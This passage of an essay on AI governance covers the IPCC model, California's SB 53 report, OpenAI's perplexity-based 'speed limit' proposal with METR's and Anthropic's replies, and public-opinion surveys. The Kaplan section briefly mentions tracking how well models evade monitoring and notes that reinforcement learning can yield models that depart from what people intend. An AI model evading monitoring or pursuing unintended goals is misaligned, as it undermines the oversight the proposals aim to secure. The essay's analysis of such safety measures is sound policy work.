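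The usual model for such reviews is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Its scientists also assess published research without prescribing policy, but governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow, and it lets oil-rich countries bargain over the wording. But a government that has approved every sentence finds it harder to dispute the contents later. Governments don't approve the AI report this way, so it can come out every year, with shorter updates in between. However, a government gives up little by withholding its support.

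The IPCC has helped diplomats agree much more than it has helped American voters. Its first assessment, in 1990, gave negotiators a common starting point for the climate treaty that the US Senate approved two years later under a Republican president. But the American parties moved further apart on global warming as the scientific evidence became stronger. The IPCC's influence on diplomacy has also weakened. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report that the conference had requested, and in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the panel. A scientific review can help officials negotiate an agreement they already want, but it has little influence on politicians who don't want one.

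### California's expert report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics to advise California on frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had been one of the bill's best-known critics. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited public comment and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June.

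The group combined some policy advice with its account of the facts. It reviewed the evidence on AI's risks and the histories of tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet, where companies had sometimes known more about a danger than they told the public. It then recommended some general principles: developers should disclose more about their safety practices, outsiders should be able to check those practices, whistleblowers should have legal protection, and the state should collect reports of harmful incidents. The group took no position on any particular bill, but it wrote that the evidence of risks from biological weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months since its draft.

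Senator Wiener drew on the report for the duties he added to SB 53 that summer. Newsom, who had commissioned the report, signed the bill in September. The final law dropped only one of the report's major recommendations, outside checking.

This is the clearest case of an expert review leading to a law, though some of its success came from unusual conditions. The governor, who could veto the bill, had chosen the experts and publicly promised to work on a new bill. Wiener's stricter proposal had also just failed, and he might have offered a milder one even without the experts' advice.

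The report only partly won over opponents. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. Andreessen's firm called some provisions thoughtful but objected to a state regulating how companies develop models. That objection is about federal and state powers, so no review of AI's dangers could settle it. Few Republicans voted for the final bill. The experts seem to have had the most influence on people who already accepted that there should be some law and were arguing about its contents.

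### What two rival forecasts agreed on

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" the same month, and readers soon treated the two as opposites. That November, authors from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* listing what they agreed on. They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do nearly all human mental work, close to the AI in the scenario.

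| What AI is and will be | What people should do about it |
|---|---|
| AI will be at least as important as the internet | AI should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems |
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Transparency, audits and incident reports are useful |
| If strong AGI were developed and deployed soon, it would not be a normal technology | Governments should become able to track what the industry is doing |
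| Models will soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good |
| Models may still fail regularly at mundane tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | A secret, very rapid burst of AI progress would be bad, and governments should watch for one |
| Nobody has solved alignment | |

The statement left the largest dispute open. One side thought strong AGI might be a few years away, and the other thought this unlikely. Several of the shared beliefs are therefore conditional. Both sides could agree on what would follow if strong AGI arrived soon without agreeing that it would.

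Still, the list was useful because it corrected the impression that Narayanan and Kapoor considered AI unimportant, or that Kokotajlo's group was certain of its dates. The forecast about benchmarks has also held up. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete.

The right-hand column lists governance questions on which people with very different forecasts reached the same answer without first settling the facts. But none of the authors was a prominent opponent of regulation, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already supported transparency rules. A joint statement by Kokotajlo and Andreessen would have been a harder test, but nobody has attempted one.

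### Perplexity as a speed limit

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and in November he included "speed limits" among his principles for a law. Any such limit requires a way to measure speed. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) a measure that developers have used for years.

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it then predicts text it has not seen. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

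log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, which is a perplexity of about 2.7. OpenAI measured this on its own source code, and code is more predictable than most prose.

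Pachocki argued that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor, so laboratories should track progress in prediction. He proposed that they adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. To start the process, he published OpenAI's scores. This gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, but he thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

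Eight days later Altman and Brockman made the broader proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that they wanted the first check to test how well people can monitor a model. They did not say where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

#### What the scores showed

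Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published a calculation from his data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, letting the slope change once. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the right token would grow by about 2 per cent in a year at the old rate and by about 17 per cent at the new one.

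The figure of seven is a rough estimate, because the data covered 13 models, few of them from after the change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

People also disagreed about what caused the change. Someone worried about runaway progress might see it as the first sign of AI speeding up its own development. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI was widely known to have struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and Brockman had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the steep part of the graph shows OpenAI catching up, and the pace should slow again once it has.

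The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was partly an artefact of measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz doubted this but said that OpenAI admits it tested its models on a small amount of text. He also noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. The later model can do far more in practice, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years did not show up in its perplexity scores.

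In 2026 METR found the reverse, with loss falling much faster but no matching jump in two indices that combine results from many capability tests. METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December and reported by Techkoll, is that the balance between two kinds of progress has changed over time. Models can improve by lowering their loss or by making better use of a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. The second kind can raise test results while loss barely moves.

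#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. He had led a well-known 2020 study of how predictably loss falls as models grow. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three faults as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), lists them with his figures.

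Loss doesn't capture what models learn after pretraining through reinforcement learning, when developers reward them for solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on a combined measure of capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

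Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game. A developer could adjust its training to make the model's loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay under the limit at almost no cost.

His remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica also cites Kaplan's post, which says that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. They might then move ahead faster once the limit lifted.

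The first objection is strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki also proposed using "other measurements". Kaplan's suggestions are therefore closer to an amendment than a rejection. He would also track what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The worry about gaming remains even with several measures, because a developer that could easily disguise one score would have less to hide in the others.

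Companies would find it hard to compare their scores even if nobody cheated, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a document, with a total negative log-probability of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their log-perplexities would be 1.0 and 1.25, although they predicted the document equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a correction that converts both to the same number of tokens, which shifts scores by up to about a fifth. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic used different data, so nobody can tell from their published curves which company is ahead.

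*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that lower perplexity does not guarantee more right answers. For example, two models might each answer two questions that have two possible answers. The first model gives the correct answer a probability of 51 per cent both times, so it gets both right. The second gives the correct answer 99 per cent on the first question and 40 per cent on the second, so it gets one wrong. The second model has the lower perplexity because its high confidence on the first question outweighs its mistake on the second.

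#### A measurement with consequences

Hardly anyone outside the laboratories argued about pretraining loss before November 2026. Once OpenAI proposed limits based on it, the choice of text, how it was divided into tokens and the stage of training could decide which company had to stop. OpenAI published its scores and its proposal together, so nobody can tell how people would have argued about the scores alone. Some questions, such as whether two straight lines fit the data, would have come up anyway, but the objections that companies would game the rule or be pushed towards reinforcement learning exist only because of the proposal.

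Those objections can still be honest. A measure that is accurate enough for keeping records may not be accurate enough for settling a claim, especially if someone with a stake in the result can manipulate it. Both companies have a commercial interest in which measure becomes the standard, but they published figures that outsiders could use to test their arguments.

The disagreement was also unusually friendly. Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on the calculation, called perplexity a natural measure to base limits on. Kaplan welcomed the data and offered to work on shared measures. All of them wanted some way to slow AI down. An opponent of any limit would have had less reason to suggest improvements and could have just quoted the flaws.

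Other proposed measures have similar weaknesses. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had suggested publishing how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, developed the last idea in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They propose that companies log every use of their chips and disclose the share that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent under a slowdown. They published a list of ways to cheat alongside the plan and concluded that its basic version could not verify a slowdown. They think stricter audits could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

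Secrecy is a problem for all of these measures. Anthropic gave METR unusually close access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but a sceptical reader has to take both on trust. Full access might not have ended the argument either, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers thought that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

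### What happens when the public hears both sides

Members of the public don't sell AI models, and most have never publicly defended a position on AI. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed them about AI policy in March 2024 and in the summer of 2025. Respondents get a briefing on a proposal and see arguments for and against it before giving their view. Experts from each side check that the briefing is accurate and that the arguments are the strongest available.

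The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the second survey, of 1,202 adults, which began a week after the White House published its plan to win the AI race. Between 59 and 69 per cent found convincing the arguments against regulating AI that makes decisions about people's lives, such as the claim that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing, so at least a third must have found arguments on both sides convincing.

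| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| AI that makes decisions about people must pass a government test before use | 84% | 81% |
| Government may audit such AI and require companies to fix problems | 82% | 78% |
| Companies must tell the government how they trained such AI, if asked | 77% | 76% |
| A ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83% | 78% |
| A treaty banning weapons that fire without human control | 75% | 77% |

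The gap between the parties never exceeded 5 points, compared with 24 points in the Annenberg survey on whether the government had done too little. People in strongly Republican and strongly Democratic states differed more, by 11 points on testing before use. Support for most of the proposals had changed little since 2024, but support for the weapons treaty had fallen from 81 to 74 per cent.

The researchers did not report what people thought before the briefing, and no comparison group went without it, so they cannot say whether the arguments brought the parties together or people already agreed. Participants came from online panels that anyone can join, and only 7.9 per cent of those invited took part. The test before use was for software that makes decisions in areas such as hiring and health care, not for frontier models. The survey does show that hearing good arguments against a rule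 need not split people by party, at least when nobody tells them where the parties stand.

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 measured opinions on AI existential risk before and after a public event. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys, out of about 180 who came.

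People were asked twice how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. This exaggerates the change, because people chose among wide bands and 61 per cent chose the same band both times. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Before the event, people gave similar estimates regardless of how much they knew, but afterwards those who knew less tended to give higher ones. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, after about an hour.

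The audience put the risk at 50 per cent before the talk began, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge is not typical. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who later helped to write up the results. Kestin asked the other side's questions, but nobody was on stage to defend the view that the risk is small. The survey had no questions about party or regulation. The results are good evidence that a persuasive speaker can change newcomers' views, but weak evidence of what a balanced debate would do. The forecasters in the 2023 collaboration, who already knew the arguments, barely changed their views in eight weeks.

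*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that asked 746 people to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. People changed their views more when they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other members of the public, than when an agent spoke for them. Most also preferred taking part themselves. In a separate test with simulated people, an agent got more of what its person wanted when it wrote longer messages or was less cooperative. Telling it to argue more analytically made no significant difference.
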